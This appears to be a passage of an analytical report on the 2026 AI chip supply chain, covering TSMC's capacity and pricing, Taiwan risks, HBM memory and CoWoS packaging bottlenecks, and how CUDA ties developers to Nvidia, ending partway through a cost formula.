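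Engineers reduce defects by tracing each one to the machine or step that caused it, and the more wafers they process, the faster they learn. Phone chips are usually the first products made on a new TSMC process, because a small die is less likely to contain one of its early defects. By the time TSMC uses the process for large AI accelerators, phone companies have paid for much of the learning. A competitor without such customers has to learn from fewer wafers, often while making larger chips, more of which are lost to defects. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, gave up on 7-nanometre manufacturing in 2018, which left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies outside China trying to make leading-edge chips.

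### TSMC in late 2026

TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 41% more than a year earlier, with a gross margin of 66.4%. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that high-performance computing brought in 68% of that revenue and smartphones 21%. High-performance computing includes processors for ordinary servers and personal computers, so AI's share is smaller than 68%. TSMC now expects full-year revenue to grow 44% in dollars, according to *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026).

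In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion, with 70 to 80% going to leading-edge processes. Its results so far this year and its fourth-quarter forecast imply annual revenue of about $176 billion, so it is spending around 35% of its revenue on new capacity. It spent about 30% in each of the previous three years, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*.

Nearly 20 plants are under construction. TSMC plans 13 in Taiwan over the next few years, including packaging plants, and five or six abroad. According to the October earnings call transcript that 张 published in *台积电法说会*, one 3-nanometre plant in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, should start volume production in the first half of 2027 and another in the first half of 2028. A 3-nanometre plant in Arizona should start in the third quarter of 2027, and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than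 double its annual 2-nanometre capacity in 2027.

This construction may not end the shortage. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said in October that the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers were raising their forecasts while TSMC was building, and Wei could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow (郑). In 2025, memory and packaging limited accelerator production much more than processor wafers did. But by January 2026, TSMC was calling its own wafers the main bottleneck for AI, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

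TSMC has an interest in making demand sound strong, and it relies on forecasts from customers who may overstate their needs to be sure of getting enough chips. Wei acknowledged the problem in July, saying of the forecasts that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore lowers these forecasts, and it has sent its own staff to check construction and power supplies at American data centres. Its spending of $60 billion or more this year is the best evidence that it believes its own estimate of demand, since it will be left with plants it doesn't need if the estimate is too high.

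Wei also said that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive the increase. Like Nvidia, TSMC therefore has to ration its supply. Wei told analysts that TSMC works with customers to divide its wafers between ordinary processors, GPUs and other accelerators. A change in that division could delay an AI developer's chips even if the developer had a firm order with the chip's designer. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources thought TSMC sounded more willing in the October call to use this bargaining power.

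### Samsung, Intel, Arizona and Terafab

Samsung is the most experienced alternative to TSMC. It began volume production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, and its memory business is earning enough to pay for more plants. In July 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract from Tesla, running to 2033, for chips from a new plant in Taylor, Texas, which it planned to open in 2026. The contract should give Samsung the volume it needs to improve its yields. It still has to prove that it can make very large dies economically, and it has to persuade chip designers to share their plans with a company that competes with some of them.

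Intel began volume production on its 18A process in Arizona in late 2025, mainly for its own processors. In July 2025 it warned investors that it might pause or abandon the next process, 14A, if it could not find a large customer. Intel has strong support from the American government, and an analyst on TSMC's July call said several American companies were talking to Intel or Samsung. Government money can pay for a plant, but the plant will lose money until chip designers commit to it, and they are reluctant to commit before they have seen good yields.

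Wei told the analyst that customers can't change foundries quickly. He estimated that it takes about five years to learn a process, run test chips, prepare capacity and reach high volume. Switching to a production line that Samsung or Intel already runs should be quicker, though the customer would still have to rework its design to fit the new foundry's rules.

TSMC's plants in Arizona are the surest way to get more leading-edge chips made outside Taiwan. The first has been making 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, and the second should start production in 2027. In July TSMC raised its planned investment there by $100 billion, to $265 billion, but gave no schedule for the additional spending. It is also considering sites in Texas. Because production abroad is expensive, TSMC expects its foreign plants to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points in the coming years. The American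 plants protect customers against some disasters in Taiwan but leave them dependent on TSMC and on the engineers in Taiwan who develop each new process.

Tesla and SpaceX plan to build their own chip complex, Terafab, on two sites in Texas. Construction began at Tesla's Austin campus in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Plan $16.8 Billion Chip Production Complex in Texas*, while the main production site will be in Grimes County. The first phase there will cost $16.8 billion, and the total could reach $119 billion, according to News.at's *Musks Mega-Fabrik* (2026). The first phase's cost equals only about three months of TSMC's spending at its 2026 rate.

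Elon Musk, who runs both companies, is aiming for volume production in the second half of 2028 but said the date had "big error bars", as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* reports. That would be about two and a half years after construction began in Austin, half the time Wei considers necessary for an experienced chipmaker. Musk also said that ASML and other suppliers had brought forward their deliveries to Terafab. Six days earlier, ASML had said it could not fully meet demand for 2027 and 2028, so supplying Terafab sooner may delay deliveries to other customers.

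What Terafab lacks most is a proven manufacturing process and people who know how to run it. TSMC is discussing whether it could use the project's capacity, but Wei insists that TSMC would have to operate any plant involved. That arrangement would make Terafab more likely to succeed, but it would add to TSMC's capacity without giving customers a new competitor to buy from.

### The exposure to Taiwan

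The common estimate that Taiwan has 92% of leading-edge manufacturing comes from a 2021 industry study, which counted factory capacity below 10 nanometres in 2019. Plants in Arizona and newer processes at Samsung and Intel have since made it out of date. Production of AI chips may be more concentrated than a national share suggests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which examines how governments could monitor chip production, notes that most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's 5-nanometre process and that probably only two or three plants supported it. Newer accelerators have begun moving to 3 nanometres, but a fire or a long power cut at a single site could still hold up a large part of the world's supply.

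Earthquakes are the most frequent danger, but so far they have done little lasting harm. TSMC put its losses from the large earthquake of April 2024 at about NT$3 billion, and those from another in January 2025 at about NT$5.3 billion, or roughly $160 million. These figures cover damage and ruined wafers after insurance, but not customers' losses from delays. TSMC had most of its machines running again within days both times. An earthquake that broke the lithography machines would be much worse, because ASML has no spare capacity to replace them.

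Energy is a more serious weakness. Taiwan imports well over 90% of its energy and generates nearly half of its electricity from gas that arrives by ship. TSMC's managers said in January that Taiwan's power supply was their first concern (Statementdog). The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade for its 2025 study *Lights Out?* and concluded that energy was the island's weakest point. It calculated that, at normal rates of consumption, stocks of natural gas would run out in about ten days and coal in about seven weeks. The government could keep the chip plants running for longer by rationing power to homes and other industries.

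Bloomberg Economics published the best-known estimates of the wider damage in January 2024. It estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade without a war would cost about 5% of world output in the first year. These figures depend on how the economists specified the two scenarios and on the several models they used to estimate the effects of lost chip supplies, disrupted shipping, sanctions and falling financial markets. The figures don't measure how likely either event is. They also cover the whole economy without separating out the losses from AI chips, and they predate most of the present building boom.

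A country that captured the factories intact would still need foreign gases, chemicals, spare parts and engineers to run them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes more generally that foundries depend on foreign equipment and materials, just as American chip designers depend on Asian factories. This mutual dependence gives every side a reason to avoid a war, but a government that decided to fight anyway might give little weight to the chips.

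If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped production, AI services would keep running on the accelerators already in data centres, but growth would suffer because it comes almost entirely from new chips. New supply would shrink to what TSMC's Arizona plants, Samsung and Intel could make, and developers that already had many accelerators would gain a lasting advantage over those still waiting for delivery.

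TSMC's building programme will reduce this exposure to Taiwan only slowly. About 70% of the plants it plans over the next few years will be there. It started 2-nanometre production in Taiwan in late 2025, while its second Arizona plant will open nearly two years later with the older 3-nanometre process.

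## High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A processor die that passes its tests at TSMC still needs high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. Shortages of these two inputs limited accelerator production in 2025. Memory has since become even scarcer, and its makers are selling their output years in advance.

### Why the memory sits beside the processor

Engineers can shorten the time a processor spends waiting for data by sending more bits a second over each wire or by adding wires. An ordinary server memory module sits on a circuit board and sends 64 bits at a time. At 6.4 billion transfers a second, it delivers about 51 gigabytes a second, so it would take about 65 modules to match the memory bandwidth of one H100. The wires on a circuit board are too thick for thousands of them to reach one chip, and driving each wire faster uses more power and distorts the signal.

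High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses many more wires than conventional memory and keeps them very short. A stack of HBM4, the newest generation, has 2,048 data connections. Each carries 8 billion bits a second, so the stack delivers about 2 trillion bytes a second.

To build a stack, the manufacturer makes holes through DRAM dies and fills them with metal, forming vertical connections called through-silicon vias. It then thins the dies and bonds them on top of one another with the vias aligned. A logic die at the bottom controls the stack. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes a typical stack as eight memory dies on one logic die, and the 36-gigabyte version of HBM4 has twelve memory dies. Each extra layer adds another chance of a defect that ruins the stack. If every layer has a 99% chance of surviving, 89% of twelve-layer stacks work (0.99¹²), but at 97% only 69% do.

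CoWoS, TSMC's main packaging method, stands for "chip on wafer on substrate". TSMC puts the processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. It then mounts the assembly on a substrate, which connects it to the circuit board. Large silicon interposers are expensive and tend to warp. CoWoS-L, the most widely used version, therefore has an interposer made of a cheaper organic material, with small silicon bridges embedded only where chips exchange data. If a package fails, TSMC has to discard the processor and all the memory attached to it.

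### The smallest of three limits

A designer can finish only as many accelerators as its scarcest input allows:

Finished chips = y × min(D/d, M/m, P)

D is the number of good processor dies, and d is the number in each accelerator. M and m are the corresponding numbers for memory stacks. P is the number of packaging slots, and y is the share of packages that work.

Suppose each accelerator needs two dies and eight memory stacks, as Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs do. In one month, the chip's designer gets 1,000 processor wafers with 29 good dies each, 96,000 memory stacks, and 900 packaging wafers that each hold 15 accelerators. Ninety-five percent of the packages work.

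| Change in supply | Dies suffice for | Memory suffices for | Packaging slots | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14,500 | 12,000 | 13,500 | 11,400 |
| Twice the processor wafers | 29,000 | 12,000 | 13,500 | 11,400 |
| 25% more memory | 14,500 | 15,000 | 13,500 | 12,825 |
| 25% more memory and packaging | 14,500 | 15,000 | 16,875 | 13,775 |

Doubling the wafers adds no finished chips and leaves 34,000 good dies in storage. Adding 25% more memory raises output by only 12.5%, because packaging then becomes the limit. If the next model needed twelve memory stacks instead of eight, the original memory supply would be enough for only 8,000 accelerators.

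### Epoch AI's estimates for 2025

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of HBM and CoWoS packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. It modelled all three inputs, measuring HBM by value and counting dies made on 3- to 5-nanometre processes as advanced.

The researchers estimated the supply of dies by dividing TSMC's revenue from these processes by estimated wafer prices and adding an allowance for other foundries, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For memory, they used Micron's public estimates of the whole HBM market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so they used analysts' estimates for the end of each year and assumed steady growth in between, which gave about 600,000 wafers.

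The demand estimate combines the number of chips sold, inferred from company revenues, with the unsold chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It then multiplies these counts by the number of dies and the amount of memory and packaging area that each design needs.

Epoch AI assumes in its model that processor dies are made about 16 weeks before a chip ships and packaged about 8 weeks before. It therefore compared chips shipped in 2025 with processor wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and with memory from about November 2024 to November 2025.

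Many inputs are uncertain, including prices, yields and these time lags. The researchers gave each a range and a most likely value, then recalculated the shares many times using randomly drawn values. They reported the median and the range that held 90% of the results. Because they drew each input independently, that range may be too narrow if several estimates are wrong in the same direction.

The model also depends on information that companies don't disclose. They report revenue by business segment, not by chip, and don't say how much of their inventory is memory and how much is half-finished accelerators. Epoch AI left out Google's and Amazon's inventories, so it probably understated the two companies' use.

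Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a more detailed, quarterly version of the model with a ten-week lag for dies. This version gives 90% for HBM, 87% for CoWoS and 10% for dies, so the main finding doesn't depend on the choice of lag. The results are also close to several analysts' estimates, though the agreement with SemiWiki's is weaker evidence because Epoch AI used SemiWiki's capacity figures as an input.

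Few products other than AI chips use HBM or CoWoS, so these four companies would buy most of the supply even in a glut. Their high shares alone therefore do not prove a shortage, but they do show how AI companies could get more of each input. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out that AI companies could get more processor wafers by outbidding makers of phone and PC chips. They had almost nobody to outbid for packaging or finished memory stacks, so they had to wait for new capacity.

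The tightest limit had already shifted once, from packaging to memory. The four companies used 99% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in the first quarter of 2025, but only 83% to 86% in each later quarter, as TSMC expanded it. Their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 on the H100, and American export restrictions had shut out most Chinese buyers (Epoch AI).

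### The tightest limit in 2026

Processor wafers became much scarcer in 2026. New accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin use TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and TSMC has been converting 5-nanometre equipment to make more 3-nanometre wafers. *谁在抢CoWoS？*, from 华尔街见闻, reports an estimate by the bank UBS that TSMC's 3-nanometre lines are running at 108% of rated capacity this year. UBS expects AI chips for data centres to account for 35% of demand for these wafers in 2026 and 72% in 2027, while Apple's share falls from 38% to 14%. AI companies can therefore still gain wafers that would have gone to phone chips, but far fewer of those wafers will be left by the end of 2027.

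Packaging also remains scarce. In July, C.C. Wei of TSMC called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). Two months later, Chen (2026) reported that 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre wafers and packaging were all in short supply (*TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*).

Memory probably remained the tightest limit for the industry as a whole, with wafers now close behind. In May, Epoch AI described all three HBM suppliers as effectively sold out and expected memory to remain a bottleneck through 2027. Prices are further evidence of this. Reports put next year's increase for HBM4 at more than 100%, while Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* describes a much smaller rise for packaging. The comparison is imperfect because TSMC deliberately charges less than the shortage would allow.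 The tightest limit can differ between buyers. Nvidia has contracts for memory and may be short mainly of wafers, while a start-up may be unable to get memory at all.

### Who gets the packaging capacity

The table shows Morgan Stanley's forecasts of demand for CoWoS and similar packaging, as reported by 华尔街见闻. These are analysts' estimates based on talks with suppliers, not allocations that TSMC has published. The percentages are rounded.

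| Customer | 2026, thousand wafers | Share | 2027, thousand wafers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 780 | 56% | about 1,220 | 46% |
| Broadcom | 300 | 22% | 484 | 18% |
| AMD | 130 | 9% | 530 | 20% |
| Amazon's chip suppliers | 88 | 6% | 126 | 5% |
| MediaTek | 40 | 3% | 180 | 7% |
| Others | 46 | 3% | 140 | 5% |

Google is not listed separately, but its TPUs account for most of MediaTek's demand and part of Broadcom's, which also includes network switches. More than half of AMD's rise comes from server processors rather than accelerators, and companies other than TSMC will package those processors. *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026) likewise reports that Morgan Stanley attributes the shift to demand for processors that run AI agents.

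According to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*, Wei has told investors that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers". Even without favourites, a customer that can forecast large orders years ahead is easier to plan for.

Some investors blame packaging for a reported cut in Google's 2026 TPU production target from four million to three million, but the claim is unconfirmed. The investor-news item *Google Slashes 2026 TPU Target 25% Due to Taiwan Semiconductor CoWoS Bottleneck* attributes it to unnamed industry reports and quotes nobody at Google or TSMC. Shipment estimates do make four million look out of reach. Epoch AI puts the first quarter at about 441,000 TPUs, and Somala and You put Broadcom's third-quarter shipments at roughly 800,000, so Google would have needed almost 2.8 million more from the other two quarters. These estimates do not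 show that Google ever planned for four million, or that packaging caused the shortfall.

Forecasts disagree about whether packaging will still be scarce in 2027. In June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) reported investors' estimates that the gap would halve by the end of this year and shrink further in 2027. UBS expects the industry's capacity to grow from 160,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 250,000 a month at the end of 2027. If capacity grows steadily, the industry could process about 2.46 million wafers in 2027, close to the 2.475 million UBS expects customers to want. Another estimate in 华尔街见闻 puts the shortfall at 700,000 wafers. That estimate may count only TSMC's capacity, which is planned to reach 170,000 wafers a month and would fall about 640,000 wafers short of Morgan Stanley's figure for total demand.

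Competitors can enter packaging more easily than leading-edge chipmaking. The Taiwanese company ASE plans to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027, and Amkor of the United States plans to reach 30,000. Together with TSMC's plans, these expansions would lower the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, from 8,100 in 2025 to about 5,200 for packaging capacity. Intel offers its own method, EMIB, which also uses small silicon bridges, and the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports that Intel has won an order for a future Google TPU. Packaging equipment takes seven to nine months to arrive, so late orders could delay these plans.

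### Memory sold years ahead

No comparable newcomer is about to enter the HBM market, and the three suppliers have changed how they sell. Memory makers used to renegotiate prices every few months. Samsung is now moving 60 to 70% of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements, Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung*. *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals* (Han, 2026) gives three to five years as the usual length. SK hynix has contracts for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026).

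Contracts on this scale leave customers without them to absorb the whole shortage. Suppose contracts cover 65 of every 100 units of output, while total demand is 110. If contract customers get everything they ordered, the other customers want 45 units but have to share 35, so 22% of their orders go unfilled. If the shortage were spread evenly, only 9% of each customer's orders would go unfilled.

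Large customers have reportedly offered to go beyond contracts and pay for new SK hynix production lines, and even for the EUV machines in them (Epoch AI). Unlike a promise to buy, a prepayment gives the memory maker money to build with, but few companies can afford one.

The price of a 36-gigabyte HBM4 stack could rise from $600 to $1,300, according to a Korea Economic Daily report relayed in *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026). *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026) gave a similar forecast from industry sources in July. A Rubin GPU has eight stacks, so at the higher price its memory would cost $10,400 instead of $4,800, and the memory for a rack of 72 GPUs would cost about $400,000 more. These are projections, and customers with long-term contracts may pay less.

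Rising prices for ordinary DRAM help to explain the increase in HBM prices. Li (2026) argues in *SK Hynix's HBM paradox* that they strengthen SK hynix's position in negotiations over HBM4. A manufacturer that can earn as much from ordinary memory has little reason to make HBM, which is harder to produce, unless HBM prices rise too.

In the third quarter of 2026, SK hynix had an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80%, compared with about 67% for Nvidia. SK hynix says the memory shortage could last through 2030 (Ganglani), and its chief executive expects 2027 to be the worst year (Roach, 2026). Samsung also expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and to last through 2028.

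Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts and sign contracts, but independent analysts also don't expect the shortage to end soon. Masters (2026), in *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle*, a summary from the research firm Gartner, expects DRAM to stay in short supply through 2030 and new capacity to make little difference before 2028. Hwang (2026), in *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*, is more optimistic and expects a turning point in 2028.

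The research firm IDC (2026) attributes this scarcity partly to deliberate restraint by manufacturers that put profit ahead of volume. SK hynix plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on capacity this year, up from about 30 trillion in 2025, but that is less than half its operating profit for a single quarter. More spending would not bring quick relief, because a new plant takes more than three years, according to Dan Kim of the research firm TechInsights, quoted in *AI가 바꾼 공식* (박지은, 2026).

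### Who is outbid

HBM competes with ordinary DRAM for the same factories. Its dies are larger and more of them fail, so a gigabyte of HBM takes up far more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. Micron has put the ratio at about three to one for the previous generation, HBM3E, which means each gigabyte of HBM displaces about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. All three suppliers acknowledge that they favour HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*.

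AI companies can pay more for memory than makers of cheap phones can, because it is a smaller part of what they buy. Direct costs are about a quarter of Nvidia's prices, and memory was about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips at the end of 2025. Memory is therefore at most about $17 of every $100 that Nvidia's customers spend. Counterpoint's figures for DRAM revenue and volume imply that the average price per gigabyte rose about 4.5-fold in a year. After such a rise, a phone maker that once spent $25 on memory for each cheap phone would spend more than $110. Its margins are too thin to absorb the increase, so it would have to raise the price, fit less memory or stop selling the model.

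Makers of phones, PCs and game consoles have seen their margins fall and are finding it harder to avoid raising prices (Ganglani). TSMC said in July that component prices were hurting demand for consumer products. Its revenue from smartphone chips fell 4% in the second quarter while high-performance computing grew 20%, though one quarter's decline can have other causes. Hively (2026) reports in *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* that buyers of graphics cards are also paying more.

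Smaller buyers may be unable to get memory at a reasonable price. Many of them rely on module makers, which buy memory chips and assemble them into the sticks that go into PCs. Manufacturers are tightening supplies to module makers for 2027, according to *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* (Han, 2026). Some American companies are considering Chinese suppliers instead.

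Carmakers spend little on memory relative to the price of a car, so higher memory prices alone should not stop production. A shortage can, because a car that lacks even one inexpensive chip can't leave the factory. Carmakers are vulnerable to shortages because they often use older types of DRAM, which memory manufacturers would rather replace with more profitable ones, and because a new part has to pass months of safety and reliability tests.

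### How the shortage could become a glut

Memory shortages have usually ended in gluts. High prices lead every manufacturer to build plants at once, and the plants open together a few years later. By then most of the money has been spent, so each company keeps producing as long as the price covers its running costs. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, and SK hynix lost 7.7 trillion won that year.

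The same process may be under way again. Samsung and SK hynix plan to spend 800 trillion won on four more memory plants in southwestern Korea (박지은), and Chinese companies are adding ordinary DRAM. *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (Wang, 2026) describes investors' worries that AI spending will lead to oversupply. *Samsung's $34 Billion HBM Bet Raises Memory Glut Risks* (Castellano, 2026) argues that the danger will come only when the new factories start production.

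New plants may not meet demand if AI companies keep buying at the present rate. A fall in AI spending would be more dangerous, because it could raise the supply of ordinary memory as well as reduce demand. Manufacturers would move wafers from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, gaining about three gigabytes for each gigabyte of HBM they gave up. At the same time, customers that had ordered more than they needed would cancel orders or use up their stocks. SK hynix's shares have lost about half their value since the middle of 2026, partly because investors fear such a slowdown. The Bank of Korea estimates that spending cuts by American technology companies could reduce South Korea's exports by up to $100 billion.

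Long contracts should make any slump less severe than the one in 2023. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* also argues that the market is becoming less cyclical because most HBM is not an interchangeable commodity. But HBM is therefore harder to resell if its intended buyer no longer wants it, and a contract only protects the supplier while the customer can pay. A glut before 2028 looks unlikely, since few large plants will be ready by then. After that, the risk depends mainly on AI spending. In a glut, phone makers and AI start-ups would gain from lower prices, while companies that had reserved memory years ahead could pay more than newcomers.

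## CUDA: why software ties AI developers to Nvidia

A developer that has secured accelerators still needs software to run models on them. Nvidia's software is CUDA, a proprietary platform of compilers, libraries and programming tools. It is free to download, but Nvidia licenses it only for use with its own GPUs. AMD offers a largely open-source equivalent, ROCm, and Google has separate software for its TPUs. CUDA is older than either, and AI researchers developed most of their code on it.

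### From a line of Python to the chip

Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves. Most work in PyTorch, an open-source Python library originally developed at Meta. In PyTorch, one layer of a neural network can be written as a line such as `y = x @ w`, where @ means matrix multiplication. For example, x and w might each be a 4,096 by 4,096 grid of numbers in the memory of an Nvidia H100.

PyTorch checks where the numbers are and what format they have, then hands the job to cuBLAS, Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic. Nvidia-specific code enters here. The developer's own line would be the same on any chip. (For other common operations, such as convolutions, PyTorch uses a sister library called cuDNN.)

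cuBLAS contains a large collection of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on an accelerator. Nvidia's engineers have tuned them for different GPUs, number formats and matrix shapes. The library selects the kernel that should be fastest for this case, Nvidia's driver places it in a queue, and the GPU spreads the work over its 132 processors.

A good kernel reduces memory traffic by computing the result in tiles. Each number in the result depends on a row of 4,096 numbers from x and a column of 4,096 from w, so a chip that fetched them separately for each result would read 8,192 numbers per result. If it computes a tile of 128 by 128 results together, it can read 128 rows and 128 columns once and reuse them, an average of 64 numbers per result.

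The best tile size depends on the chip. This multiplication has 1,024 tiles of that size. If each processor handles one tile at a time, the H100 needs eight rounds and keeps its processors busy 97% of the time. AMD's MI300X has 304 processors and needs four rounds, but only 112 of them have work in the last round, so its processors are busy 84% of the time on average. A kernel moved to the AMD chip without retuning could give correct answers but leave about a sixth of the chip's processing capacity idle.

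Engineers write kernels in CUDA C++, a version of C++ with additions for parallel work. Nvidia's compiler translates the code into PTX, an intermediate language common to all Nvidia GPUs, and then into machine code for a particular GPU model. The driver can also compile PTX for a GPU released after the program, so old programs usually keep working on new Nvidia hardware.

PyTorch can bypass part of this chain. Its `torch.compile` feature automatically generates many kernels in Triton, a Python-like language from OpenAI. The Triton compiler can produce code for Nvidia or AMD chips.

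| Task | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the model | PyTorch or JAX | PyTorch or JAX | Mainly JAX |
| Multiply matrices | cuBLAS | hipBLASLt | XLA compiler |
| Other neural-network operations | cuDNN | MIOpen | XLA compiler |
| Write a custom kernel | CUDA C++ or Triton | HIP or Triton | Pallas |
| Exchange data between chips | NCCL | RCCL | XLA compiler |

AMD's edition of PyTorch even keeps the word "cuda" in the command that selects a GPU, so that existing scripts run without changes.

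NCCL, in the last row, matters once a model needs more than one chip. In training, the chips have to add up their corrections to the weights. One way is to arrange them in a ring and cut the corrections into as many pieces as there are chips. Each chip passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the piece on. When every piece is complete, the chips send the finished pieces round the ring again. With N chips and S bytes of corrections, each chip sends

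2 × (N − 1) / N × S

A model with 70 billion weights has 140 gigabytes of corrections, at two bytes per correction, so each of eight chips sends 245 gigabytes. This takes about half a second over the H100's NVLink connections, which carry 450 gigabytes a second in each direction, and almost five seconds over an ordinary 400-gigabit network link. Engineers avoid some of this delay by starting the exchange before the arithmetic finishes.

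NCCL detects how the chips are connected, then sends data around a ring, sends it through a tree or, on suitable Nvidia hardware, has the network switches do the additions. AMD based RCCL on NCCL's published code, but Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025) judged in *AMD 2.0* that the gap between the two was widening as Nvidia added features.

### From graphics cards to AlexNet

In the early 2000s, a researcher who wanted a GPU to do scientific calculations had to write them as graphics operations. Ian Buck, a doctoral student at Stanford, built a language called Brook that removed much of this work, and then joined Nvidia. The company announced CUDA in November 2006 and released it the following year. It supported CUDA on consumer graphics cards as well as expensive scientific ones, so a student with a gaming computer could learn it.

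AI researchers were a small share of CUDA's early users. *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors* (Raina, Madhavan and Ng, 2009) reported that a GPU could train some networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet image-recognition contest. They had trained it for five or six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, using CUDA code that Krizhevsky wrote to run the network's convolutions. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

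Other groups copied the method and the hardware. In 2014 Nvidia released cuDNN, which saved them from writing their own kernels. The popular frameworks adopted it, and by the time AMD launched ROCm in 2016, a generation of researchers had learned deep learning on Nvidia cards. Choosing Nvidia in 2012 was sensible but hardly inevitable. Nvidia had spent years on a programming platform with no large market in sight, and AMD had nothing comparable that a graduate student could install.

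### What a customer would have to replace

Rewriting code is the most visible part of leaving CUDA, but often the smallest. AMD's HIP language closely imitates CUDA, and a conversion tool can rename most of a program's commands automatically. The remaining problems come from code that assumes Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, while AMD's MI300 chips use groups of 64, so a kernel that depends on groups of 32 can fail or give wrong results. Programmers also have to rewrite passages in PTX by hand.

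Tuning code for AMD's ROCm takes longer. FlashAttention, a fast method for the part of a language model that relates words to one another, appeared first as CUDA code. According to Patel and colleagues, an optimised ROCm version took several quarters to arrive. Mamba, a rival to the standard model design, followed the same pattern. Its inventors released only a CUDA version, and AMD's engineers had to port it.

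But tuning also goes out of date. *FlashAttention-3* (Shah et al., 2024) reports that FlashAttention-2, written for older Nvidia chips, reached only 35% of the H100's peak speed, while the new version, rebuilt around the H100's new features, reached up to 75%. Developers with hand-tuned kernels therefore have to redo some of the work for every Nvidia generation, and switching to another supplier at those moments takes relatively less extra work.

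Trained staff and mature tools are harder for a rival to copy. Patel and colleagues count four million outside developers on CUDA, who write tutorials, answer one another's questions and find bugs. In AMD's ROCm, by contrast, a fault could go unnoticed for months. One such fault affected PyTorch's standard attention function, which nearly every language model uses. AMD had also given its programmers less than a twentieth as many GPUs as Nvidia had given its own, and paid them less. Engineers who turned down jobs at AMD said the work felt like porting features that Nvidia had built two years earlier. The account, from April 2025, also says AMD had improved rapidly in the preceding four months.

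Nvidia also restricts translation through its licence terms. Some programs, such as ZLUDA, let software built for CUDA run on other companies' chips without access to the software's source code. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA 13.3, forbids users to take apart the code that the toolkit produces in order to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform". A separate clause lets users develop applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". Nvidia can also end the licence of anyone who takes part in a legal case against it over the toolkit.

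Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* reports that the translation clause has been in the licence installed with the software since version 11.6, and names ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers as the apparent targets. The clause covers only compiled output. Developers still own their applications under the licence, so a company can compile its own source code for AMD chips with AMD's tools. The terms mainly hurt customers who depend on someone else's compiled program. Courts might not enforce the terms everywhere, since European law voids some contract terms that forbid decompiling a program to make other software work with it.

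### When switching pays

A customer should move if the yearly saving exceeds the yearly cost of porting its software and keeping the port up to date. Let P be the hourly price of an Nvidia chip, R the price of a rival's chip, t the rival's throughput as a fraction of Nvidia's, and N the number of Nvidia chips the customer would replace. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so

Yearly saving = N × 8,760 × (P − R/t)

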